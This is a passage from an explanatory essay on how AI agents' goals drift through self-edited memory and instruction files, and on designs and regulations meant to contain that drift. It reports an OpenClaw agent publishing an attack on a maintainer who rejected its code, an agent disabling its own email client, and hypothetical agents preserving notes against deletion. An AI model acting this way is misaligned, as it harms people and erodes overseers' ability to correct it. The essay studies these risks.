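where μ is how quickly the layer changes, c how strongly it affects later behaviour, r how easily people can reverse its changes, and o how much of it they can observe. All four range from 0 to 1. With Tallam's illustrative values, memory's score of 0.61 comes from 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.65/0.6. The self-description changes faster, but it scores far lower because people can easily read and restore it.

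A change in one layer can spread to another before anyone reverses it. An agent with instructions to decide quickly in its self-description may save notes that encourage quick decisions, and those notes remain after someone restores the old description. Tallam calls this the ratchet problem and tested it on an agent that ran on OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini. Tallam edited the agent's self-description, replacing instructions to be careful and open about uncertainty with instructions to give short, decisive answers with few caveats. After the edit, users repeatedly asked for speed, and the agent chose what to remember. Tallam then restored the original description and kept the memories.

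A larger model, gpt-4.1, scored the agent's answers to five tasks on a scale of 1 to 7. The agent had to say what to do about a suspicious payment in one task, and whether to install a security patch that might break a customer's system in another.

| Self-description | Memories | Decisive style | Awareness of uncertainty | Match with current self-description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 2.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
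| Edited | None | 7.0 | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited | Kept | 7.0 | 3.8 | 7.0 |
| Original, restored | Kept | 5.4 | 4.0 | 3.6 |

Tallam summarises the result as a hysteresis ratio, the share of a change that remains after someone reverses its visible cause:

(5.4 − 2.0)/(7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

About two thirds of the shift towards a decisive style persisted. The estimate comes from one small model, five tasks and an AI judge, and Tallam presents it as preliminary.

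Tallam also did not test the users' requests on an agent that had kept its original self-description throughout, which makes the ratio harder to interpret. The requests were direct, and one asked the agent to remember that speed mattered more to the team than completeness. An agent whose self-description was never edited might have saved the same requests and behaved in the same way. If so, the ratio measures how far users' remembered preferences outweigh a self-description, and the earlier edit had no lasting effect of its own. Either way, restoring the file that people can most easily inspect did not restore the agent's behaviour.

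### The agent that attacked a software maintainer

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun, which could edit its own instruction file, submitted a code change to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the change because the project requires a human who understands each change. The agent then published a post attacking his character, as Shambaugh recounts in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026).

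Before anyone had taken responsibility for the agent MJ Rathbun, Shambaugh wrote on The Shamblog that someone might have told it to hit back at people who tried to stop it, or that the behaviour might have emerged as the agent repeatedly edited its own goals.

The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and shared the agent's SOUL.md file, which The Shamblog reproduces. The operator called the project a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software, and said most of their messages to it were five to ten words long. They denied ordering the attack or reading the post before it appeared. The file describes the agent as a "scientific programming God" and contains instructions to have strong opinions, not to stand down when it is right, to champion free speech, and not to be an asshole. It contains no instructions to attack anyone and none of the tricks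 people use to get round a model's safety training.

Accounts differ on who wrote the combative lines. IEEE Spectrum's *An AI Agent Blackmailed a Developer. Now What?* attributes "Don't stand down" to the agent itself. The operator says they do not know when that line or the one about free speech was added or changed. Shambaugh points out that several lines, including the one about free speech, contain spelling mistakes and sound human, while many others resemble AI writing. OpenClaw's standard file also includes an invitation for the agent to revise it. A record of the edits might have shown who wrote the lines, but according to Slashdot, the operator deleted the agent's virtual machine and said that its internal structure could not be recovered.

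Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an AI agent. He does not divide the 75% between the case where the operator wrote the file and the case where the agent edited it, because he thinks the truth is probably somewhere in between.

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler et al., 2026) gives some reason to doubt that MJ Rathbun acted alone. The OpenClaw agents in the study rarely scheduled work for themselves and usually asked their owners for detailed instructions, even when told to act independently. But MJ Rathbun's operator had told it to set up its own reminders, and usually told it to respond without asking when it reported comments on its work. Agents can also act drastically without a rewritten instruction file. One agent in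 the study disabled its own email client to protect a secret for someone who was not its owner, after that person repeatedly pressed it to delete the message.

If MJ Rathbun wrote the combative lines, it rewrote part of its own stated goal, which is the clearest way a system's values can change. If the operator wrote them, the agent was playing a role it had been given. The attack would look the same in both cases. The case is also weak evidence about frozen weights, because the operator switched the agent between models from several companies, and its instruction file may have changed less than its weights.

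### Whether the agent changed or only its input

A sceptic can accept all these results and still deny that any model's values changed. A model with frozen weights is a fixed rule that turns text into probabilities for the next token, so it responds to the same text in the same way every time, apart from randomness in sampling. On this reading, GPT-5.4 was always disposed to cut corners for people who seemed impatient, and the memories only triggered that disposition.

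The sceptic's claim is true by definition if it is only about the weights. But the delivery agent consists of its weights and its notes together, and different notes can make it choose different routes for years. The sceptic's description would also fit every agent in Everitt and colleagues' model, and the company cannot use it to determine whether the agent treats a note as information about how to satisfy customers or as something to pursue for its own sake.

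Suppose the agent has written "keep routes short" in its notes. The company could run several tests to see how the note affects it.

| What the company does | If the agent treats the note as information | If the agent treats the note as a goal |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes all its notes | It stops favouring short routes | It stops favouring short routes |
| Deletes only this note | It stops favouring short routes | It may continue because of other notes it has written since |
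| Shows it that short routes no longer satisfy customers | It changes the routes | It keeps the routes short |
| Asks it where to build a new depot | It picks the site that would satisfy the most customers | It picks the site that would make routes shortest |
| Tells it that someone will delete the note tomorrow | It does nothing | It may copy the note elsewhere |

With frozen weights, deleting every note must bring back the old behaviour if nothing else has changed, so doing this cannot show which of the two readings is correct. If the old behaviour does not return, the company should look for the change elsewhere, such as in the instruction file, a scheduled task or a program the agent has written. Redwood Research counts shared code and workplace chats as possible forms of long-term memory for this reason.

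Tallam's experiment comes closest to the second test, since Tallam reversed one change and kept the notes that followed. The trading simulation in which cutting emissions stopped being useful after a certain point resembles the third test. Most of the newer models passed it when working from their own history. When they inherited GPT-4o-mini's history, most kept the old stocks but invested new money for profit, which fits neither column neatly.

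The depot question tests whether an effect carries over to a different task. Dabas and colleagues found such an effect when notes about private life changed decisions in finance and healthcare. But their models may have been inferring what the user wanted. A version in which the user asks for the most careful option, while the notes still describe an impatient person, would help rule this out.

None of these experiments tested whether an agent would try to save a note after being warned that someone was about to delete it. The deliberate kind of spread that Redwood Research describes depends on agents doing something like trying to save the note.

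## Designs that limit what the changeable part can do to goals

*Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents* (Herd, Read and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes four kinds of goal change in AI systems. Two are by-products of learning. An example of motivation drift is someone learning to like mushrooms, and an example of representation drift is someone deciding that cows are pets too and beginning to protect them. The other two are deliberate. In motivation hacking, an agent edits the part of itself that scores or rewards it, so that success becomes easy. In representation hacking, it changes what it perceives or believes so that its goals seem fulfilled. For example, an agent that values fluffy rabbits might simulate some instead of looking after real ones.

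Herd and colleagues argue that designers can probably eliminate some of these changes, but that each remedy makes another kind of change more likely.

### How one remedy undoes another

A designer can hard-code the goal and make the agent work out the full consequences of each plan, which stops it from forming new wants by associating things with reward. The delivery agent would then predict customer satisfaction every evening and never come to want short routes for their own sake.

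A hard-coded goal still depends on learned concepts, which is how the agent came to count accounts instead of people. To prevent this change too, designers would have to define the goal completely by hand, without relying on the agent's intelligence to interpret any of it. Herd and colleagues think this is impossible, or at best impractically slow, for a goal such as human happiness.

Wants that spread by association offer some protection here. Herd and colleagues give the example of a Christian who helps the poor because God commands it, then loses their faith but keeps helping the poor. Similarly, the delivery agent might have come to value thank-you notes because they used to come with satisfied customers.

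| | Household route | Wholesaler route |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied accounts | 9 | 12 |
| Thank-you notes | 5 | 1 |
| Total, if the agent values both equally | 14 | 13 |

An agent that values only satisfied accounts takes the wholesaler route, while one that also wants thank-you notes keeps serving households, even though its concept of a customer has changed. But the process that gave it this desire could just as easily have made it want short routes.

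The same process also makes hacking more likely. Herd and colleagues imagine a device that would put its owner into permanent ecstasy without harming their health. A person who added up future rewards would accept it, while a person who judged it by their present goals would have a reason to refuse, because the device would make them stop caring about those goals. Even the second person might accept, because people have learned to value new sources of pleasure in general. Value can also spread from real things to imitations, so an agent that likes thank-you notes might start writing them to itself.

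An agent could avoid motivation hacking by using its present goal to score every future it predicts, as the realistic agents described by Everitt and colleagues do. Herd and colleagues are not entirely convinced by this solution, and it takes far more computation than looking up stored estimates. To resist representation hacking as well, the agent would need a goal defined so that no simulation could satisfy it.

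### Whether the trade-off is necessary

Herd and colleagues do not claim to have proved their dilemma. They write that many schemes are possible and that the differences between them are likely to matter. They suggest one compromise, in which an agent could use stored estimates to decide which lines of thought to pursue and full forecasts to decide what to do.

Suppose the delivery agent has 10,000 possible routes and time to forecast 300 of them each evening. It uses its stored estimates to choose the 300, then takes the route with the best forecast. The agent will no longer take a short route when it has forecast a better one, but if the estimates strongly favour short routes, all 300 may be short. The company could have the agent choose 30 of the 300 at random instead. If 1% of all routes are good for evening deliveries, these random choices give the agent about a 26% chance of forecasting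 at least one good route on any given evening, and a 95% chance over ten evenings. They take up a tenth of the agent's planning time, so it keeps most of the efficiency of using stored estimates.

Daniel Dewey's value learner, which infers its goal from evidence, is also an exception to the dilemma, which assumes that a goal is either written out by hand or free to spread by association. The value learner can use all its intelligence to interpret its goal, and nothing becomes a goal just because it accompanies reward. However, the system may manipulate the evidence.

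Herd and colleagues discuss a rule that Tom Everitt and co-authors proposed to prevent this. Under the rule, the agent may not take an action that it expects to shift its beliefs in a particular direction. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.3 to the idea that people are what matters. An honest question to the manager might raise or lower this number, but the average over the possible answers is still 0.3. Persuasion that reliably lowers it to 0.1 would break the rule. Herd and colleagues think that such remedies may work but that their complexity adds risks. The trade-off therefore applies fully only to the two extreme designs, and intermediate designs can reduce it, though with some drawbacks.

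### Inserting a desire and limiting later ones

*Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI* (Byrnes, 2023) proposes letting a system learn concepts first and then giving it a desire directly. Programmers would find a concept such as "human flourishing" inside the trained system and edit the critic, the part that rates plans, so that it assigns this concept a very high value. Herd's *We have promising alignment plans with low taxes* describes a way to do this by evoking the concept in the system and then setting the connections from the active units to the critic. John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, made a similar proposal in 2022. Byrnes expects beliefs and desires to be separate learned structures, while Wentworth expects a single structure that contains both.

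The system has to keep learning about the world to do anything important. But programmers could switch off the algorithm that updates its desires. Byrnes considers it more realistic to restrict that algorithm so that the inserted desire never fades and no other desire becomes comparably strong.

Suppose the delivery agent values each satisfied customer at 1, and its programmers limit every other desire to 0.5. A later route that satisfies 9 customers then scores 9, while a short route that satisfies 6 scores only 6.5, even with the desire for short routes included. If the agent acquired seven such desires and the short route met them all, it would score 9.5 and win. The programmers would therefore need to limit the combined value of these desires as well as the value of each one.

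A simpler design lets the system learn its desires from reward and stops the updates after a set time. Programmers often stop training early when a model begins to fit chance patterns in its data, on the assumption that it learns the simple, true pattern first. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes doubts that the intended desire is simpler than the alternatives. If a system learns to avoid getting caught before it learns to be honest, its desires are wrong from the first update, so there is no good time to stop.

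Byrnes therefore prefers to block some updates and allow others, and he thinks human compassion may already work this way. He imagines an all-powerful being offering him buttons that each harm distant aliens in exchange for some benefit, with no chance that anyone will find out. He would accept a speck of dust in one alien's eye to spare 100,000 people from HIV, but he would refuse to destroy a planet of happy aliens to get his spouse a bubble tea. An AI system rewarded only for its visible behaviour would tend to learn that harm is worthwhile when nobody sees it.

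His explanation is that the brain learns to recognise other people with the help of built-in detectors for faces, voices and touch. When nobody is present, the learning stops but the recognition continues, so people do not gradually unlearn compassion for those who are absent. The delivery company could copy this by updating the agent's idea of a satisfied customer only when a driver has spoken to someone at the door. The agent would then learn nothing from ordering programs' automatic confirmations.

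Limiting desires does not stop the concepts behind them from changing. Byrnes compares the inserted desire to a building on "shifting sand". A limit of 0.5 on other desires does not stop the agent from choosing 12 satisfied accounts over 9. A new situation may also fit one part of a concept and conflict with another. In Byrnes's example, talking an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of their faith could count as helping them or as overriding their wishes. A person would think it over and consult their feelings, but an AGI might form a preference almost at random, dislike every option and do nothing, or build new concepts that it does not value.

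One commenter replies that models such as Claude Opus already reason in detail about unfamiliar moral cases. Byrnes answers this kind of objection by saying that such cases are not really unfamiliar to the models, because the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it. He would prefer to insert a desire for something precisely defined, but he knows of nothing that is precise in every possible future, safe for a powerful system to pursue single-mindedly, and useful for protecting society against other AI systems.

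Byrnes also thinks the system would not deceive itself into believing that people were flourishing, because it would judge a plan to do so by its present desires. Byrnes himself would not respond to a villain's threat to blow up the moon by taping a paper circle to the ceiling and persuading himself that it was the moon. In the comments, a reader objects that people do this kind of thing all the time. Some bodybuilders inject oil to imitate muscle, and people who value harmony often just avoid conflict, which makes the conflict harder to resolve. Someone who already accepts the paper moon will also judge any correction by that standard, and the real moon is harder to protect. Judging plans by present desires, which is supposed to keep good desires from being corrupted, can therefore also preserve poor ones.

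In 2023 Byrnes wrote that he did not know whether his plan would lead to a good future. By the end of 2025 he was more pessimistic, writing in *My AGI safety research* (Byrnes, 2025) that the plan seems to clash with continuous learning and changing concepts. The main alternative is to build something like human social instincts into the reward function. He sees severe problems there too, because those instincts may work well only in an agent that thinks at human speed and lives among people of similar power.

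### Many weak constraints

Loosemore prefers many weak constraints to a single coded goal, and he calls his design swarm relaxation. Many small units keep adjusting to one another to satisfy the constraints that link them. Thoughts and decisions are states that satisfy most of the constraints reasonably well. Motives work in the same way, so the system does not rely on an explicit calculation of utility. Herd and colleagues describe the result as a centre of gravity that a change in one concept can hardly move.

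Suppose 100 equally strong constraints affect the delivery agent's choice, and 70 of them favour the household route. If the agent regroups its records and reverses 10 of those 70, the household route still wins by 60 to 40. If the regrouping changes the concept of a customer and reverses 25 constraints that depend on it, the wholesaler route wins by 55 to 45. The protection depends on how many constraints rely on the same concept, and a concept as central as "customer" may affect a large share of them.

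Change can also be too gradual to attract attention in any single month. If one constraint reverses each month, the wholesaler route has a majority after 21 months. The company could not find the problem by reading the code either, because no line contains the goal.

Loosemore says that such a system would correct itself and would keep the code that checks its plans against its makers' intentions in the most secure place possible. In a later discussion of the paper, he acknowledges that he did not describe swarm relaxation in enough detail to explain how the correction would work.

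### An outside judge

In *Chinese Parent Theorem* (2010), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel outlines a system that can rewrite most of itself while a separate program keeps evaluating it against its original goal. The title comes from a friend's remark that such a system needs a traditional Chinese parent to nag it about what it is supposed to be doing. In *GOLEM* (2014), Goertzel develops a design of this kind and describes his argument for it as informal.

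The 2010 version has three parts that the system cannot replace. A Goal Evaluator outside the system scores possible future worlds, a Tester checks how well a prediction program would have done on past records, and a Metaprogram installs whichever programs score best. The system can replace the other programs. The Predictor forecasts the results of a plan, the Searcher looks for better programs, and the Operating Program chooses the system's actions.

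This would have stopped the delivery agent's drift towards short routes. A Predictor that still predicted that short routes would satisfy customers would have failed the Tester's check against recent records, and the Metaprogram would have replaced it with a better one.

The check would not have stopped the change from people to accounts. A Predictor that groups its records by account forecasts orders better, so it passes and the Metaprogram installs it. The Goal Evaluator then receives a description of tomorrow that contains twelve satisfied accounts and no separate entry for people. Its code has not changed, but everything it reads now comes from a part of the system that can change. The company could prevent this by requiring every Predictor to describe the future in the original terms, but then no later version could give the Goal Evaluator a distinction that the designers had missed.

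Goertzel conjectured that the system would provably keep its structure if the Goal Evaluator worked correctly and nobody interfered with the hardware. He began a proof but did not finish it. He thought the hardest problem was building an Evaluator that updates its goal as the world changes while staying true to the goal's original spirit. If another program judged the Evaluator, something would have to judge that program too, and the series would have to end with a person, a group of people or some fixed code.

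### Goals about how goals change

By 2024 Goertzel had lost confidence in unchangeable parts. Goertzel (2024), in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, argues that a system's adaptable parts will often find ways around its fixed ones, and that it might also ask or bribe other people to change them. He proposes to give the system a metagoal, a goal about how its other goals may change. (*Alignment as a Dynamic Process* (2022) similarly recommends designing a function that guides an agent's changing aims towards an equilibrium, instead of choosing the aims in advance.)

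The simplest metagoal tells the system to make each change to its goals smaller than the last. If G(t) is its goal at time t, N is the interval between checks and d measures how different two goals are, the rule is

d(G(t+N), G(t)) < c · d(G(t), G(t−N))

where c is a number below 1. With c = 0.5, a first change of size 0.1 can lead to a total change of at most 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.025 and so on, which is 0.2. With c = 0.9, the limit is 1.0.

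Goertzel connects this rule to the contraction mapping theorem. Let F be the process that turns the system's state at one time into its state at the next. F is a contraction if, for any two states x and y,

d(F(x), F(y)) ≤ k · d(x, y)

with k below 1. Under standard conditions, there is then exactly one state that F leaves unchanged, and repeated use of F leads towards it from any starting point.

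An example with one number shows what this does and does not guarantee. Let x be the weight the delivery agent gives to short routes, with the rest on satisfied customers. The company wants x to be 0. Two possible processes are F(x) = 0.5x and F(x) = 0.5x + 0.4. Both halve the distance between any two values, so k is 0.5.

| Step | F(x) = 0.5x, starting at 1 | F(x) = 0.5x + 0.4, starting at 1 | F(x) = 0.5x + 0.4, starting at 0 |
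|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.825 | 0.7 |
| Eventually | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

In the last column, the agent starts with exactly the goal the company intended and ends by giving most of the weight to short routes. For a process of the form F(x) = kx + b, the end point is b/(1 − k), and the contraction condition limits k but not b. The condition also makes the starting goal irrelevant in the long run, which is a strange property for a method meant to preserve goals.

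The metagoal does not guarantee a contraction. It compares an agent's new goal with its own earlier goals, while a contraction has to bring the goals of any two agents closer together. One agent's goal might move from 0 to 0.1, 0.15 and 0.175 and settle at 0.2, while another's moves from 1 to 0.9, 0.85 and 0.825 and settles at 0.8. Each change is half the size of the one before, so both agents obey the rule with c = 0.6, but they never reach the same goal. This is better than a contraction for a designer who starts with a good goal, because the starting point still matters and a small first change keeps the agent near it.

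Goertzel presents his argument as semi-formal and lists seven ways it could fail. For example, random events may disturb the goals faster than the metagoal steadies them, or the system may gradually modify itself in ways that weaken the metagoal. The measure d may also miss important changes. If it compares only the wording of goals, it will not detect that "customer" has come to mean "account".

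In more flexible versions, the system may also change the metagoal and the measure, provided that these changes shrink too. Another series of metagoals allows goals to keep changing at a limited pace. A limit of 0.01 a day would let the weight on short routes rise from 0 to 1 in 100 days. Goertzel accepts that the goals may end up far from where they started, because he neither expects nor wants advanced systems to keep the exact goals of present-day people. He proposes experiments with metagoals in existing systems but reports none.

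### Checking memory against a permanent record

In language-model agents, the notes are usually the changeable part that most needs control. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) discusses agents that repeatedly summarise their own memories. A user's remark that they like mildly spicy food might become "likes spicy food" and later "loves very spicy food", until the agent recommends ghost pepper wings.

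The SSGM framework has two memory stores. The agent works from one, which it can revise. The other is a log of the original observations, which can be added to but not changed. Before a new note enters the working memory, the system checks it against a set of protected facts and rejects it if it contradicts them. The system also filters what the agent retrieves, so that the agent sees only notes that are recent enough and that it has permission to read. At regular intervals, the system corrects the working memory by comparing it with the log.

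Lam and colleagues state a theorem about how periodic corrections limit the build-up of error. If each revision adds an error of at most ε, the total after T revisions can reach Tε. If the system corrects its memory every N revisions, the error can grow only to about Nε, plus whatever the correction leaves behind. With one revision a day and an error of 0.002 each time, the error could reach 0.73 in a year without corrections, but only about 0.014 with weekly ones. The theorem assumes that each correction brings the memory back close to the truth, which would be difficult in a real system.

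The framework could help with some changes of goal. Suppose the manager says that this month's petrol bill is high, and after several summaries the delivery agent's notes contain the line "what the company really cares about is fuel". Comparing the notes with the log would show what the manager said. The check on new notes would probably not have caught the error, because caring about fuel does not logically contradict a protected instruction to satisfy customers. A note such as "Keep routes short" would pass for the same reason.

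Rebuilding memory from the log does not help when the original observations are what changed the agent. For example, the requests for speed that Tallam's agent saved were real, so the rebuilt memory would contain them again. Something also has to interpret the log, and if the agent's own model does this with its current notes in view, the notes may influence its interpretation.

Lam and colleagues describe the framework as conceptual and have not tested it. They set out three hypotheses for later experiments, including that drift will level off in agents that use the framework and keep growing in those that do not. They expect the checks to slow the agent down. Strict checks may also reject legitimate new information, such as a customer's new address, and they consider telling drift from a genuine update an open problem.

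### What each safeguard relies on

All of these designs rely to some extent on data that the system can change, but they differ in how much and where.

| Design | What the system cannot change | What the safeguard takes from changeable data |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted desire | The strength of the desire and the limits on others | The concept that the desire refers to |
| Many weak constraints | No particular goal | Nearly everything |
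| GOLEM | The Goal Evaluator, Tester and Metaprogram | The Predictor's description of the future |
| Metagoals | In the simplest version, the metagoal and the measure of change | The goals and, in other versions, the metagoal and the measure too |
| SSGM | The log and the protected facts | The notes it checks, and possibly the interpretation of the log |

The weak constraints depend most on such data, and SSGM's log depends on it least. The log has this advantage only if it records events before the agent sorts them into its own categories. A log entry reading "account 4471 satisfied" would already contain the delivery agent's mistake. If the log instead kept the driver's recording of what someone said at the door, the company could still count the people after any number of revisions.

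## What fixed code allows people to predict

If the delivery company could predict what its agent will do, it would matter less whether the agent's values had changed. Muehlhauser and Wang disagreed about how far a fixed goal allows people to predict this. Wang wrote that even goals that never changed would not fully determine the consequences of a system's behaviour, which also depend on its knowledge and resources. Designers might be able to guarantee safety by fixing those too, but he thought the result would be an ordinary computer program with no intelligence.

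Muehlhauser agreed that nobody could predict the exact behaviour of an advanced system. He thought people could still predict its aims, and that the more knowledge and resources it had, the more confident they could be that it would achieve them. His example was a superintelligent machine whose only final goal is to play through the video game Super Mario Bros within 30 minutes. An observer could be fairly sure that the machine would finish in time without knowing which jumps it would make.

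### Predicting the outcome without the steps

Suppose the delivery agent has parcels for 100 customers tomorrow, 40 of whom live across a river, and the city closes the bridge overnight. The agent's goal is the same in every row below, but the results are very different.

| What the agent has | What the vans do | Satisfied customers |
|---|---|---|
| News of the closure and time to replan | Use a tunnel further north | 95 |
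| News of the closure but no time to replan | Skip the far bank | 57 |
| No news of the closure | Queue at the bridge and run late everywhere | 40 |

Muehlhauser's prediction applies to the first row because he assumes a system with plenty of knowledge and resources. Wang defines intelligence on the assumption that a system never has enough of either, so his systems belong in the other two rows. The claims are compatible, and which one applies depends as much on the task as on the system. The same agent might have ample resources for delivering ten parcels in a town it knows well, but far too few for delivering a thousand in a snowstorm.

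More knowledge does not improve the prediction if the observer is wrong about the agent's goal. Someone who reads the line of code about satisfied customers will predict the routes badly if the agent has come to prefer short routes for their own sake, as in Wang's goal alienation, or if it now counts accounts instead of people. Muehlhauser's method uses the agent's effective goal. The company has to observe or test the agent to identify that goal, and the line of code is only one piece of evidence.

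A goal also lets people predict only the outcomes it specifies. If people know that a machine's goal is to finish a video game, they still cannot predict what it would do to a person who tried to switch it off halfway through. Muehlhauser expected advanced systems to have many unintended consequences because people do not know how to tell such a machine to do what they want.

A simple system can be easier to predict than a clever one. If a delivery planner always orders its stops by distance from the depot, the manager can work out tomorrow's route with a map and foresee that the planner will fail when a bridge on the route closes. With a very capable agent, the manager can predict the number of satisfied customers but not the route. The hardest agent to predict is somewhere in between, because it is clever enough to abandon the usual route but can't reliably find a better one.

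### Why no checker works for every program

A theorem that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953 limits what the company can predict about the agent's behavior by reading its code. The theorem concerns properties of what programs do, rather than how their code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether it has the property.

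The proof relies on Alan Turing's 1936 result that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will finish or run for ever. Suppose the company had a perfect checker for the property "at some point sends out a van at midnight", and someone wanted to know whether a program P, which has nothing to do with vans, will ever finish. They could write a new program that first runs P and then, if P finishes, sends out a van at midnight. The new program has the property only if P finishes, so the checker's answer would show whether P finishes. Since this would work for every such P, it would contradict Turing's result, so a perfect checker for midnight vans cannot exist. A similar argument works for other properties, such as "eventually neglects customers to keep routes short".

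The theorem rules out a checker that is right about every program. It still allows a checker that sometimes answers "don't know", and it allows proofs about particular programs, especially those written to be easy to check. Suppose the last step of the planner's code changes any departure time before 6 a.m. to 6 a.m. and any time after 9 p.m. to 9 p.m. One can then prove in a few lines that the planner never orders a midnight departure, whatever its data layer contains. Programmers have proved much more about larger programs. In 2009 a research group in Australia completed a computer-checked proof that seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines, does what its specification requires, assuming that the hardware and a few other components work correctly.

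Such a proof covers the program's output. Wang made a related point to Muehlhauser when he wrote that only theorems can have "proved correctness", while conclusions about the world can at most have strong evidence. The company can prove that the program never orders a van to leave at midnight, but not that tomorrow's customers will be satisfied, because that also depends on the traffic and the drivers.

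### Counting the possible memories

Rice's theorem applies to programs with unlimited memory, but every real computer has limited memory. Suppose the agent's code is fixed, its memory file holds 8,000 bits, and it can receive only a finite number of different messages each day. A checker could start from the memory state at launch, try every possible message, list each new state that results, and repeat this from each new state. When no new states appeared, the list would contain every state the agent could ever reach, and the checker could search it for midnight vans.

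The question is therefore decidable in principle, but testing every situation would take too long unless the memory is very small. The times below assume a thousand tests per second.

| Size of memory | Possible contents | Time to test them all |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 1,024 | 1 second |
| 20 bits | About 1 million | 17 minutes |
| 40 bits | About 1.1 trillion | 35 years |
| 8,000 bits | About 10^2,408 | About 10^2,398 years |

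An 8,000-bit file holds only 1,000 characters of plain text, or about 170 words. Nearly all of its possible contents are gibberish that no agent would write. But Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated in 1951 that ordinary English carries roughly one bit per letter. By that estimate, about 2^1,000 notes of this length are plausible, or 10^301, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

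A proof can cover all of these memories at once, as the rule about departure times does. For properties that nobody can prove, the company has to test a sample. If the agent behaves well with 300 randomly chosen memories, the company can be 95% confident that it would behave badly with fewer than 1% of such memories, because a 1% failure rate would have produced at least one failure 95% of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰).

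This calculation assumes that the company samples from the memories the agent will have in use. If the company tests the agent before taking on the evening district, the sample will contain no notes about people who are home only in the evening. The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent. If the company tests one agent over 300 evenings, a note the agent writes on the fifth evening may affect the other 295, in which case the company has observed only one history. To learn how often a year of use goes wrong, the company would have to simulate 300 separate years, or about 110,000 evenings.

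The same conditions apply to system cards, the documents in which AI developers report how they tested a new model. A test that starts with an empty memory measures how the model behaves in its first session. To measure how an agent behaves after a year of work, developers would need many separate histories of that length and a comparison showing what the memories changed. Menon and colleagues and Dabas and colleagues made such comparisons on a smaller scale, and good results without the added history did not always hold once it was added.

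### Rules for systems that keep learning

Regulators also have to decide how much a test before release can prove about a system that changes afterwards. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if it diagnoses or treats disease. Its 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, distinguishes "locked" algorithms from adaptive ones. A locked algorithm always gives the same result for the same input and does not change with use. An adaptive algorithm changes its behaviour through a defined learning process, for example to suit the patients of a particular hospital, so the same scan may produce a different result after an update.

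Whether a language-model agent with frozen weights and a memory file counts as locked depends on what "input" means. If it means all the text the model receives, including its notes, the agent is locked, apart from any randomness in how the model picks its words. If it means only the question a doctor types, the agent is not locked, because its answer to the same question can change from month to month as the notes accumulate, even though nobody has updated the algorithm. The second meaning is closer to what a patient would care about.

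According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. A manufacturer that wants to make a significant change generally has to apply again. In 2022 Congress authorised an exception, the predetermined change control plan, which lets a manufacturer seek approval for future changes in its first application.

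The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan describe the changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their likely effects. The 2024 edition explains these parts in detail and covers both automatic changes and those made by people. The FDA recommends limiting a plan to a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test, and suggests setting boundaries on automatic updates. A plan might allow retraining on new data of the same kind, or the use of images from another company's scanner, but the device must keep its intended use. A manufacturer that departs from an authorised plan will probably need to apply again.

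So far few manufacturers have used these plans. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* that Patryk Dabek and colleagues found authorised plans for only 43 of the 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Around the time of the 2024 guidance, Healthcare Dive described the AI devices on the market as locked. As of June 2026 the FDA had authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices. The Congressional Research Service found no sign that any of them used generative AI, which includes language models.

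In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on how it should regulate generative AI devices, including agents. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, explains that the existing rules may not be enough because they require new tests after a design change, and a generative system's performance may drift without any distinct change to trigger them. The FDA's discussion paper suggests repeating standard tests at intervals and having clinicians review samples of the output. The agency is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz, who works at a law firm that advises device makers, says the FDA has been reluctant to make this trade in the past. The discussion paper sets no rules, and the comment period ended on 19 October.

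The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach to systems it classes as high-risk. These systems must pass a conformity assessment, which checks that they meet the Act's requirements, and must be reassessed after any substantial modification. Under *Article 43*, a change in a system that continues to learn does not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance and documented it for the first assessment.

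For systems that learn from the results of their own actions, the EU AI Act's *Article 15* also requires providers to reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. The delivery agent could create a feedback loop of this kind if it noted that people in a district seldom report being satisfied and therefore served that district last. Parcels there would then arrive late, fewer people would report being satisfied, and the new reports would seem to confirm the note. A recital to the Act calls monitoring after sale key to dealing with the risks of systems that continue to learn.

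Article 15 does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect in July, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, which were due to apply in August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as biometrics, and from 2 August 2028 to systems covered by existing product-safety laws. The regulation amended another part of Article 43 but left the rule about predetermined changes as it was.

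Both the American and the European exceptions rely on the provider being able to describe changes in advance. If the delivery company had to follow such rules, it could specify that the agent may revise its record of when each customer is home, and that after every revision it must still satisfy 90% of the customers in a fixed set of test cases. An inspector could check both conditions. But the company could not list in advance the notes that a language model will write. It could describe them only in general terms, such as "the agent may record what it learns", which are too broad to test.

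### What a designer can promise

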